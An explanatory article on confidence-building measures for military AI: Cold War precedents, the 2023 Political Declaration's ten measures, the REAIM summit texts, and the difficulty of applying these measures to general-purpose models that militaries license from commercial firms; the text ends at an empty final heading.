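# Military AI confidence-building measures and general-purpose models built by firms

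## What is a confidence-building measure, and what is a general-purpose model?

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, by which states share information, keep in contact or limit their conduct so that others do not misread their intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the best-known early examples during the Cold War, when both feared an unintended nuclear war. Since about 2020, researchers and diplomats have tried to apply the idea to military artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2023 a US-led group of states put part of it into a legally non-binding Political Declaration. These measures concern what armed forces do, but much of the AI that armed forces now use comes from private firms, which built it as much for programmers and office workers as for soldiers and later supplied it to defence ministries.

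### Information, contact and restraint

The United Nations defines confidence-building measures as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas (2024) starts from that definition and sorts the measures into transparency, cooperation and constraint. A UN repository of military measures has five categories, and other writers use four. States do much the same things under all of these schemes. They tell one another what they have and what they plan, keep a channel of communication open, and agree not to do certain things.

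The Vienna Document is the fullest example of shared information. The states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which stretches from North America to Central Asia, adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. According to the OSCE, each state reports its manpower, major weapon systems, deployment plans and military budget to the others every year, and announces large exercises beforehand. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, a state must give notice once an activity involves 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. The European measures began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which set the threshold at 25,000 troops.

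The standard example of a contact measure is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It linked their leaders by telegraph and radiotelegraph, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline lets a leader ask what is going on before acting on a guess, without committing either side to anything about weapons.

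The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an example of states limiting their conduct. In the late 1960s, their warships had bumped one another and their aircraft had made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects towards them, shining lights on their bridges and performing aerobatics over them. Ships that shadow a rival must keep a safe distance. The agreement also provides for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and a yearly review meeting, so one measure can combine limits on conduct, advance notice and regular meetings. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman spoke for only one of the parties, though the Soviet side also kept to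 the agreement. The changing political climate may also have contributed to the decline.

These measures did not take ships or tanks away from anyone, whereas a treaty limit caps or forbids a capability. At the end of the Cold War, diplomats in Vienna negotiated both kinds of instrument in parallel. The Vienna Document contained confidence-building measures, while the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set ceilings on the tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment that each side could hold. Legal force distinguishes the two kinds less reliably. The Vienna Document binds its participants only politically, but the 1972 agreement appears in the US treaty series, as the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, with a date of entry into force.

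### What a rival learns from a voluntary step

A state can abandon a political promise with few legal consequences, but a rival can still learn from the promise, partly because it creates an expectation. If a government announces an exercise of 10,000 troops and 10,000 appear, its neighbours can relax a little. They also learn something if 40,000 appear, or if the government stops answering questions it used to answer.

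Russia's conduct before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine is the obvious recent case. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) recounts that in 2021 Moscow ignored a Ukrainian request to explain military activities near the border and insisted that it had no obligation to reply. Early in 2022 it announced that it would accept no more inspections under the Vienna Document, citing the pandemic. Those refusals could not prove that Russia planned to invade, since the pandemic was at least a plausible excuse in January 2022. They were still evidence, and neighbours had it only because there was an established routine for Russia to break. The routine did not stop the war, and according to the German Federal Foreign Office, Russia has stayed out of the Vienna Document since March 2022. Russia's silence is easy to see because fifty states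 had still sent in their military information by February 2023, four of them late.

People who recommend confidence-building measures know their weaknesses. Puscas's framing paper *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which preceded her longer report of the same title, lists selective implementation, deception, and states changing course after a shift in domestic politics. The measures also depend on things outsiders can observe. For example, inspectors can count tanks, and a captain can see whether another ship has kept its distance.

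### How the idea came to military AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the Cold War measures as one model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. Later writers tend to start from *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz and Scharre published a few months afterwards at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It set out a long list of options, offered for examination rather than as a programme. Some closely copied the old measures. An "international autonomous incidents agreement", for example, would do for drones and robotic ships what the 1972 agreement had done for crewed craft. Horowitz and Scharre noted that such an agreement has the advantage of covering behaviour, which anyone nearby can see even though outsiders can't read the program that steers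 a drone. Other options were new, such as having states publish how they test military AI without publishing the results. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that a rival who learns to test better will also field weapons that work better, so a government has to judge whether it would rather face an adversary's reliable systems or its accident-prone ones.

They took a sober view of how well such measures had worked. Agreements between India and China did not prevent the border clashes of 2020, though both sides generally kept their promise not to use firearms, which probably reduced the deaths. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Where the major powers lack a clear common interest, as in cyberspace, they saw little basis for such measures.

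UNIDIR took up the subject the following year. In her framing paper, Puscas planned a survey of risks followed by a search for suitable measures, and assured governments that confidence-building measures need not, as a rule, limit their development or adoption of AI. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, surveyed the risks. The 2024 report added the typology, a list of possible measures, and a workshop and questionnaire for states. By then, governments that disagreed about almost everything else to do with autonomous weapons spoke favourably of confidence-building measures, some as a complement to a binding treaty and others as a goal in themselves. Yet Puscas found that they had held no advanced multilateral discussion of what measures for AI would look like or which actors would take part. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*,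 looks to existing European measures for ways to make military AI more transparent. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, treats such measures as a way around the deadlock in global negotiations.

### The AI terms

To train a machine-learning model, a developer (the firm or laboratory building it) runs large amounts of data through a program that adjusts many internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good enough. For most of the field's history, developers trained each model for a single task, such as reading postcodes or detecting fraud.

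A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, for example, can write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. Much of the literature uses the term "foundation model". Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) use it in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop on measures for such models, to mean models that learn from vast amounts of data and that people can then adapt to a wide range of further tasks. One common way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Shoker and colleagues also observe that most developers of these models are not governments, and that developers do not fully know what a model can do when training ends, because some abilities come to light only when people probe it.

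Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models of their time, so which models count as frontier changes as newer ones appear. Hickey (2024) reports in *The GPT Dilemma* that the computing power used to train such models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022. Few organisations can afford to keep up with that growth.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for others to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights. Customers usually send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, though the developer can also install the model on a customer's own secure machines.

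A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions but does not itself apply force. It might rank incoming intelligence reports or draft courses of action for a staff officer. Such systems can still cause harm. Horowitz and Scharre worried about automation bias, the human tendency to defer to a machine's answer, especially in early warning, because even older warning systems without AI had a history of false alarms.

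Testing and assurance covers what defence ministries call testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, validation checks that it does what its users need, and tests and evaluations supply the measurements for both. All of this assumes a defined use, meaning a stated task and setting, such as recognising armoured vehicles in daylight drone footage over open country. The setting matters because machine-learning systems are often brittle. A system may outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly when the light, the terrain or the enemy's habits change.

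### A purpose-built program and a licensed model

Suppose a navy wants software to recognise types of warship in pictures from its patrol aircraft. Its officers write a specification that lists the classes of ship, the cameras, the acceptable error rate and the amount of haze the software must handle. A contractor collects and labels the images and trains a model on them, and the navy's testers can test the model against the specification. If the officers negotiated well, the contract also gives them access to the training data and to records of how the contractor used it. When a new class of frigate appears, the navy orders a change, and the software stays the same until someone carries out that order.

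Suppose that the same country's defence ministry licenses a large language model to summarise intelligence reports. The developer decided what the model should be good at, chose the training data and set the safeguards, perhaps a year earlier and for a market with millions of other customers. No specification mentions intelligence reports. The developer keeps the training records and will usually treat them as trade secrets. The ministry can write instructions for the model, connect it to its own files and, where the licence allows, fine-tune it. A developer that hosts the model can also replace it with a newer version or change what it refuses to do, so last month's test results may describe a product that the ministry no longer has. With open weights, the ministry has a copy that changes only when its own engineers alter it, but it still lacks the training records.

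The two cases also look different from abroad. A program for recognising warships has few civilian uses, so a neighbouring state that hears of it can guess its purpose. Hickey argues that general-purpose models make such guesses much harder because they are easy to move from one field to another. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' complaints could be adapted for intelligence analysis. An essay in Lawfare argues that this matters for diplomacy because lying is easier when it is hard to infer an owner's plans from the technology. A defence ministry might use a licence for ten thousand users to speed up paperwork or targeting, and observers abroad have nothing they can count to find out which.

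In 2013, a group of UN experts on outer space suggested that states settle several questions about any proposed measure, including who will carry it out, when, and who will be able to confirm that it has happened. These questions are easy to answer for a large army exercise, where the state whose troops are involved carries out the measure some weeks beforehand and foreign observers in the field can confirm it. They are harder to answer for the licensed language model. The ministry can report that it uses the model, and for what, but it can report how the developer trained and tested the model, and what the tests found, only if the developer has shared that information. Most of that work was also finished before the ministry signed the licence, so it is unclear whether a promise about armed forces can cover a product that existed before they adopted it.

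## What does the 2023 Political Declaration ask of armed forces?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page text in which governments set out how their armed forces should develop and use AI. It lists ten measures, lettered A to J, for each endorsing state to carry out in its own military, then six pledges about what the endorsing states will do next. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary with the same title, stress that the declaration adds no obligations under international law. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to what its US drafters meant but is not a neutral source.

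### From a US statement to a shared text

The US State Department unveiled the first version of the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Much of the content came from existing US policy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, recounts that the Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and that NATO had issued similar ones. Fifty-seven governments at the summit agreed on a separate, much narrower Call to Action, while only the United States backed the Declaration. By the end of October, it had announced no other endorser.

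US officials revised the text to attract more support, and this worked. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI governance documents, dates the final wording to 9 November. Later that month, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service, put the total at 47. By the end of December 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). More states may have joined since.

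More than half of the early endorsers were European, but they also included Japan, Singapore, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) found from archived web pages that Ukraine, Israel, New Zealand, Panama and Ethiopia joined later.

China has not endorsed the Declaration, though some press reports count it among the endorsers. The U.S. State Department's release of the same title (2023), dated 13 November, named 45 states besides the United States, and China was not one of them. In the department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official, said that the group "does not include China". The confusion probably comes from the Call to Action, which China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia supported at the same summit.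 The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia.

The February version had twelve points, all of which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The most important one missing from the final text said that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, had welcomed this sentence, which closely followed the Pentagon's own nuclear policy. He expected other governments to accept it easily, since none had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches.

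The Declaration's ten measures all call for care, but none puts a particular decision off limits to machines. An earlier version also had a provision against leaving decisions on nuclear use to AI. Palayer and Bruun report that some governments saw this provision as legitimising nuclear weapons and were reluctant to endorse the Declaration while it remained. The United States kept the promise outside the Declaration. Dean said that it had made a public commitment with Britain and France never to leave a decision on nuclear use to AI, and that it would welcome the same from China and Russia. Depp continued to argue for the lost provision in CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024).

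Other changes attracted less notice. The final text dropped wording from the February version that called on states to publish their principles for military AI, apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" and discuss how the practices should affect their exports of military AI. The February version also called on states to build military AI that could be switched off, which the final text gives only as an example of a safeguard they might choose. The final text added a reference to automation bias and a suggestion that states consider how AI could protect civilians.

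### The ten measures

All the measures apply to "military AI capabilities", which the Declaration does not define. Steene and Jenks read the term very broadly, to include weapons, decision-support systems and intelligence processing, but also payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. On this reading, a program that ranks officers for promotion and one that steers a drone are both military AI capabilities, although they need different amounts of supervision.

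Measures A, B and C deal with law and oversight. Under A, a government should make sure that its military organisations adopt and apply the principles, so a foreign ministry's endorsement is not enough. Under B, it should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that its forces use AI in line with international law, especially the law of armed conflict. Steene and Jenks suggest legal training and a system for reporting violations as further steps. Under C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The United States already requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons reach the forces. Measure C omits use in the field, which the drafters left to the measures on law, care and training.

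Measures E and G concern people and their training. Under measure E, the vaguest of the ten, relevant personnel should take "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy or use AI. Steene and Jenks illustrate this with a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which staff consider risks from the start of a project while keeping up the pace that US defence plans require. Measure G is more specific. People who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to avoid accepting its answers without thinking.

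In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), interviewers asked Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, about a case relevant to measure G. They cited reports that Israel was using a system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review, and asked whether this was the kind of automation bias that the Declaration was meant to prevent. Stewart would not discuss Lavender, but she agreed that states should take steps to prevent automation bias. Israel had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024, but the other endorsers have no agreed way of checking whether Israeli officers receive the training that measure G describes.

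Measures D, F and H cover design and records. Measure D calls for minimizing unintended bias. The word "unintended" is there because a military may want some biases. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software that deliberately favours air defence officers because the army is short of them. They also explain that the drafters wrote "minimize" because nobody could eliminate unintended bias.

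Under Measure F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. The February version required only that these be auditable, without naming the auditor. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the final wording gives no access to anyone outside the state's defence establishment. Measure F therefore has a different purpose from an inspection under the Vienna Document, which foreign officers carry out.

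Under measure H, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be designed for them. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Stewart cited lawyers who were fined after using ChatGPT to write briefs that cited invented cases. She thought that mistakes of this kind could be catastrophic in a military setting. Dean said the United States did not want countries to buy AI applications and then use them for something "they were not specifically designed to do". This concern applies directly to models that firms build for general use.

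Measures I and J cover testing and safeguards. Under I, states should test a system's safety, security and effectiveness within its defined uses throughout its life. If the system keeps learning or is continuously updated, they should also monitor it to make sure critical safety features still work. Measure I relies on H, since testers need a defined use to test against. Under J, states should be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off. Steene and Jenks mention space rockets that monitor their own flight and destroy themselves if something goes wrong, since a human controller would react too slowly.

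In both cases, the effort should match the harm that a failure could do. Steene and Jenks would expect less rigorous testing where a failure matters little. This is sensible because the same ten measures cover both payroll systems and missiles, but it leaves much to each government's discretion. Six of the ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and the Declaration has no common scale of risk that ministries could use to compare their judgements.

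### What the endorsers promise one another

Almost all of this is good domestic practice. An air force that tests its software and trains its officers will probably have fewer accidents, which benefits its neighbours. But they don't learn anything about the air force unless someone tells them what it is doing. The six pledges at the end of the Declaration are meant to address this problem.

Endorsing states pledge to make public their commitment to the Declaration and to "release appropriate information" about how they are carrying out its measures. This is the pledge closest to a traditional confidence-building measure, and the information could include the test methods that Horowitz and Scharre suggested publishing. The pledge to continue discussions among the endorsers also builds confidence, because officials who meet regularly know whom to call when a rival's system does something alarming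 and can learn what another ministry means by "rigorous" testing.

The endorsers make another pledge, to carry out the ten measures, which is mainly domestic. They also promise to support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use, and to promote the measures to states that have not joined. The remaining pledge is to promote effective implementation and to refine the measures or add new ones. This pledge could matter more than it appears to, because it would let the endorsers extend the Declaration, without starting again, to things it now leaves out.

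The information pledge is much weaker than the yearly reporting under the Vienna Document, where a missing report stands out. Under the Declaration each government decides what information is appropriate, when to release it and in what form. A government that releases nothing for three years has not missed a deadline, and its neighbours should not infer much from its silence. The Declaration also contains no promise of restraint comparable to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

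### What the endorsers have done

The endorsers held their first plenary meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to a US law firm's note, Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. Breaking Defense reported that 46 of them attended and that the other 14 delegations were observers from non-endorsing countries. Much of the agenda drew on the Pentagon's experience, including its online Responsible AI Toolkit, which the toolkit's chief architect presented to the delegates.

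The plenary divided most of the measures among three working groups:

- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, took appropriate care, auditable records and training (E, F and G).
- Oversight, under Austria, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias (B, C and D).

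Palayer and Bruun describe the tasks as holding technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards. Standards would do the most to build confidence, because a statement that a system has passed its tests means more to other countries if they know what the tests were.

Stewart defended holding these talks in private, arguing that governments needed somewhere to discuss their practical difficulties with one another and that activists and other non-governmental groups could attend the REAIM summits. That is a reasonable argument for letting officials speak candidly. But closed talks also mean that outsiders can judge the working groups only by what governments release, and that the firms that develop AI have no regular role in the Declaration's process.

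Some of the activity is public. The Pentagon published its toolkit online, so other governments can see roughly how US officials are supposed to assess AI, but not what they found. On 29 October 2024, UN Web TV broadcast a side event on the endorsers' cooperation under the Declaration's title. On the same day Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, listed the growing number of endorsers among her department's achievements.

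The endorsers had planned to meet again in 2025, but there is no readily available public record of a second plenary, of finished work by the three groups or of a formal implementation report by any endorser. The lack of records is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The endorsers meet in private, and the Declaration does not name an office to receive reports, so a short statement on a ministry's website would be easy to miss.

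The Trump administration's attitude to the Declaration is also hard to establish directly. It has been cooler towards the REAIM summits, where the Declaration began. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that both powers declined to join the text agreed at the February 2026 summit, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* noted that their delegations were substantially smaller than in 2024. Declining the new text does not cancel the US endorsement of the Declaration. Still, the Declaration depended heavily on the United States, which drafted it, recruited the endorsers, hosted the plenary and co-led the most technical working group. It is not obvious who would keep the process going if Washington lost interest, although Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal already had formal roles.

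### The case against the Declaration, and the reply

The Declaration has no verification arrangements, no deadline for carrying out the ten measures, and no body to hear complaints. Depp noted approvingly that its breadth made it easy to endorse, but that breadth also limits what others can learn from an endorsement. Few defence ministries would say they oppose testing their weapons or training the people who use them, so a rival would learn more from a promise that required a state to give something up.

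Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons had a more fundamental objection. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the negotiation of a treaty. Campaigners feared that governments would cite a voluntary text on responsible use whenever someone proposed a binding one. Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, thought instead that the Declaration went too far, because the United States was accepting restrictions that international law did not require and that its commanders might later regret. Depp replied that a weapon with unintended behaviour or undue bias is not much use to a commander anyway.

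The Declaration's defenders reply to the campaigners that a treaty was not achievable at the time. The United States, Russia and China had all obstructed earlier efforts to negotiate one, and Depp argued that widely accepted norms could become a blueprint for a treaty later. Stewart said that she could "eventually" see a place for a legally binding agreement, but she worried that governments did not yet share a definition of AI and that a treaty written around today's technology could soon be out of date. This is a better argument for starting with voluntary measures than for stopping there, because a binding agreement can allow its technical details to be updated. Stewart herself mentioned that diplomats updated the lists of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention as the need arose.

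The Declaration has not obviously displaced efforts toward a treaty, as some feared it would. Austria, one of the governments most committed to a treaty, has treated the two as compatible. It leads the Declaration's oversight working group while also sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and calling for binding rules. In November 2024, a year after the final version of the Declaration appeared, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its second resolution on such weapons. None of this proves that the Declaration helped the treaty campaign.

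Defenders also value the Declaration as a way for friendly armed forces to develop the same habits. Paul Robards, a senior data official in the Australian defence department, told DefenseScoop that endorsing it was part of building trust with partners and allies. Forces that intend to fight together have good reason to want each other's systems properly tested. Countries with more strained relations could also benefit. Greece and Türkiye, NATO allies with a long history of disputes, both endorsed it early.

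However, the Declaration is missing one of the parties to most of the relationships that people worry about. China has not endorsed it, and Russia was not on the November 2023 list. Better wording might not have brought China in. Stewart said in 2024 that China had not taken up US proposals as modest as advance notice of missile tests, even though China already had a similar arrangement with Russia. But China had supported the Call to Action in The Hague, so it was willing to join at least some statements on military AI when the United States was not the sole author.

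## What have the REAIM summits and the United Nations added?

The REAIM summits have produced three documents, the first of which was the Call to Action that China supported in The Hague. States lead the summits, but companies, universities and campaigners can also attend. Since 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, have also sponsored yearly resolutions on military AI at the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Neither the summits nor the resolutions have produced binding rules.

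### Three summits, three documents

The 2023 Call to Action was the least demanding of the three documents. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said a year later that the first summit had mostly been about creating a shared understanding of the subject. The document now stands out because it is the only one of the three that both the United States and China endorsed.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. According to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*, Brekelmans said that it set out what kinds of risk assessment states should make, conditions such as human control, and how states could use confidence-building measures to manage risks. Under the Blueprint, states should also prevent terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and keep humans in control of the use of nuclear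 weapons. A similar nuclear provision was dropped from the Political Declaration a year earlier.

About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States. Roughly 30 others, including China, sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse it. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, called the Blueprint an incremental step. He defended the slow pace, saying that many countries might not want to take part if the organisers went "too fast, too soon".

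The third summit, due in the second half of 2025, was postponed to 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain. REAIM's Pathways to Action declares that it is time to put the earlier principles into practice, and much of the text is about procedure. It recommends that governments assess a system's risks before deploying it, update the assessment as the system or the threat changes, and give operators a structured period to get used to the system before they rely on it in operations. Like the Political Declaration, it also calls for audit trails and for testing against defined uses. Two recommendations go beyond the Declaration's ten measures. Governments should set up mechanisms for reporting incidents, and they should name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work at home and deal with other countries. The endorsing states also agree that decision-support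 systems should support human judgement and not replace it.

Support for the Pathways has grown since the summit. Eighty-five states attended, and Dawn put the number of signatories at 35 on the closing day. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* named Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine as the main ones. The total had reached 40 by 26 February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. By July the official list, Spain's foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 names. Well over half are European, and the others include Japan, Australia, Pakistan, Kenya and Chile. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

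Even the July figure is below RSIS's totals for the earlier documents, which are more than 50 for the Call to Action and more than 60 for the Blueprint. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, who wrote the RSIS commentary, treat endorsements as a measure of how willing states are to accept limits on military AI. But a government can have other reasons for not signing. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of any joint statement. Harjani and Liu themselves mention the dispute over Greenland in the weeks before the summit.

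Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. If she is right, the Pathways lost some signatures because endorsing them meant agreeing to more than in the earlier texts, and other states can learn more from each signature the Pathways did get.

### The confidence-building paragraph

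Paragraph 23 of the Pathways covers confidence-building measures "where AI is applied in the military domain". States are to take these measures voluntarily and "as appropriate" to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. The measures may complement existing multilateral mechanisms, which would allow the European approach of adding AI to states' existing reporting. The paragraph then lists four items, two of which, (a) and (c), have further qualifiers about national security.

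Under item (a), states would share, where consistent with national security, "appropriate information" on their policies, principles and oversight arrangements, and on how they carry out legal reviews and risk assessments. The endorsers suggest military academies as one channel. A neighbour could learn how a defence ministry decides whether a system is lawful, but not which systems the ministry has, how many people use them or how they performed in tests. The yearly returns under the Vienna Document, by contrast, contain numbers of troops and tanks. Still, item (a) improves on the Political Declaration's pledge to release appropriate information, because it lists the subjects. A foreign diplomat can ask for a ministry's method of legal review and draw some conclusion if the ministry has none.

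Item (b) encourages regional cooperation through seminars, workshops, dialogue between regions, exchanges of lessons learned and table-top exercises. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis without moving any forces. Officers from two navies might discuss what each would do if the other's uncrewed ship changed course towards a tanker. The item has no exception for national security, probably because states can take part in these activities without revealing secrets. Some of this cooperation was already happening. UNIDIR held regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 in connection with the summits, and Kenya hosted the African ones.

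Under item (c), states would explore opportunities to visit one another's facilities and centres of excellence, or to arrange exchanges between them, if this is practical and does not compromise national security. This is much weaker than an inspection under the Vienna Document, because states would not have to admit anyone. Visitors would mostly see people at computers, so a visit would mainly be useful for the conversations. If the centre runs a licensed language model, its staff could not answer every question, because the people who trained the model work for a company and are probably somewhere else.

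Item (d) is a request that states consider crisis-communication arrangements, which descend from the 1963 hotline. Its verb, "consider", is the weakest of the four, but the measure may depend least on who built the software. A minister can telephone a counterpart about a drone that has crossed a border whether a state arsenal or a commercial laboratory trained its model. Getting a good answer is harder, because if the fault lies in a model that the ministry bought, the official who answers may have to ask the developer what went wrong, and the Pathways include no arrangement for that.

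All four items concern information or contact, and none limits what armed forces do. Paragraphs 22 and 24 are similar. Paragraph 22 contains a request for states to develop a shared understanding of what AI does in different military applications, and paragraph 24, on help for developing countries, mentions directories of contact points.

### What the Pathways ask of industry

The Pathways go further than the Political Declaration in one respect that matters for commercial models. The endorsing states address their recommendations to "all stakeholders", explicitly including industry, and the last four paragraphs deal with companies and researchers.

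Under paragraph 25, states should take part in joint initiatives with industry and universities, which would include research into robustness (how well a model copes with unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and interpretability (how a model arrives at its output). In paragraph 26, the endorsers ask governments to talk to their national industries and make them aware of the three summit documents. In paragraph 27, they invite companies to deal early with problems in user interface design and in how people and machines work together. This could be useful because a badly designed screen can encourage an officer to accept a recommendation without checking it. In paragraph 28, they call on future summit hosts to strengthen links with industry and work with it on practical guidance.

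These paragraphs do not call on developers to disclose how they trained or tested a model, or to warn a defence ministry before replacing one version with another. Nor do they include companies in the exchanges under paragraph 23. A firm could follow all four paragraphs by attending a workshop and improving its interface. The organisers knew they needed the firms, and at the summit UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for companies that work on military AI.

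Paragraph 26 also commits no government to talking to the largest AI developers, because of where they are based. Each endorsing government undertakes to approach its own national industry, but most of the firms that train frontier models are American or Chinese, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. Britain, France and Canada do have AI companies of their own to talk to.

In paragraph 11, the Pathways recognise the need for better assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and secure, and warn that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. They name as examples artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. Notably, 45 governments endorsed this reference in a text about armed forces. But it appears in a list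 of challenges to recognise, and no measure follows from it. The Pathways have no separate provision for the general-purpose models that militaries already use, although the same concern about testing applies to them.

### Why the United States and China stayed out

Neither government appears to have published a direct explanation of its decision not to endorse the Pathways, but their statements on related matters give some idea of their thinking.

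Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces in English the Chinese foreign ministry's account of what its delegate, Li Chijiang, said in A Coruña. Li called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for states to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage". He said that China would modernise its forces with AI while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. He also wanted the United Nations to play its due role, with frameworks and standards based on broad consensus. Most of this is compatible with the Pathways. The preference for the UN comes closest to explaining why China did not sign, and China's voting record gives that explanation some support, since China voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in November 2024, two months after declining to endorse the Blueprint.

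The United States has explained its position on the UN more fully than its position on REAIM. In February 2026 it voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, and its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). US diplomats had given a similar reason for opposing a resolution on military AI the previous autumn, warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). REAIM is not a UN body and controls nothing, so these statements do not strictly apply to it. But they suggest that the US position on REAIM stems from a wider change of policy under the Trump administration rather than from the wording of the Pathways, which did not yet exist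 when Washington began voting no at the UN.

Outside observers have offered more specific motives. Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which all would gain if all held back but each fears being the only one to do so. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, also used the term. Jin argues that the United States wants to protect its lead in military AI, write the rules with its allies and stay deliberately vague about what it does with autonomous weapons. China, Jin argues, doubted the meaning of phrases such as "responsible use", feared that the rules would lock in the advantage of countries that had moved first, and wanted room to catch up. Verification would be hard in any case, and broad principles were of limited value to either country.

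Jin's account of American motives comes from a rival state's party press, and even the account of Chinese motives is a journalist's interpretation, not official policy. Jin writes that the US refused to sign binding rules, but the Pathways are not binding, and a state could endorse them and still build whatever it liked. The fear of being tied down makes more sense as a worry about where a series of increasingly detailed texts might lead.

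### What the Global Commission wanted

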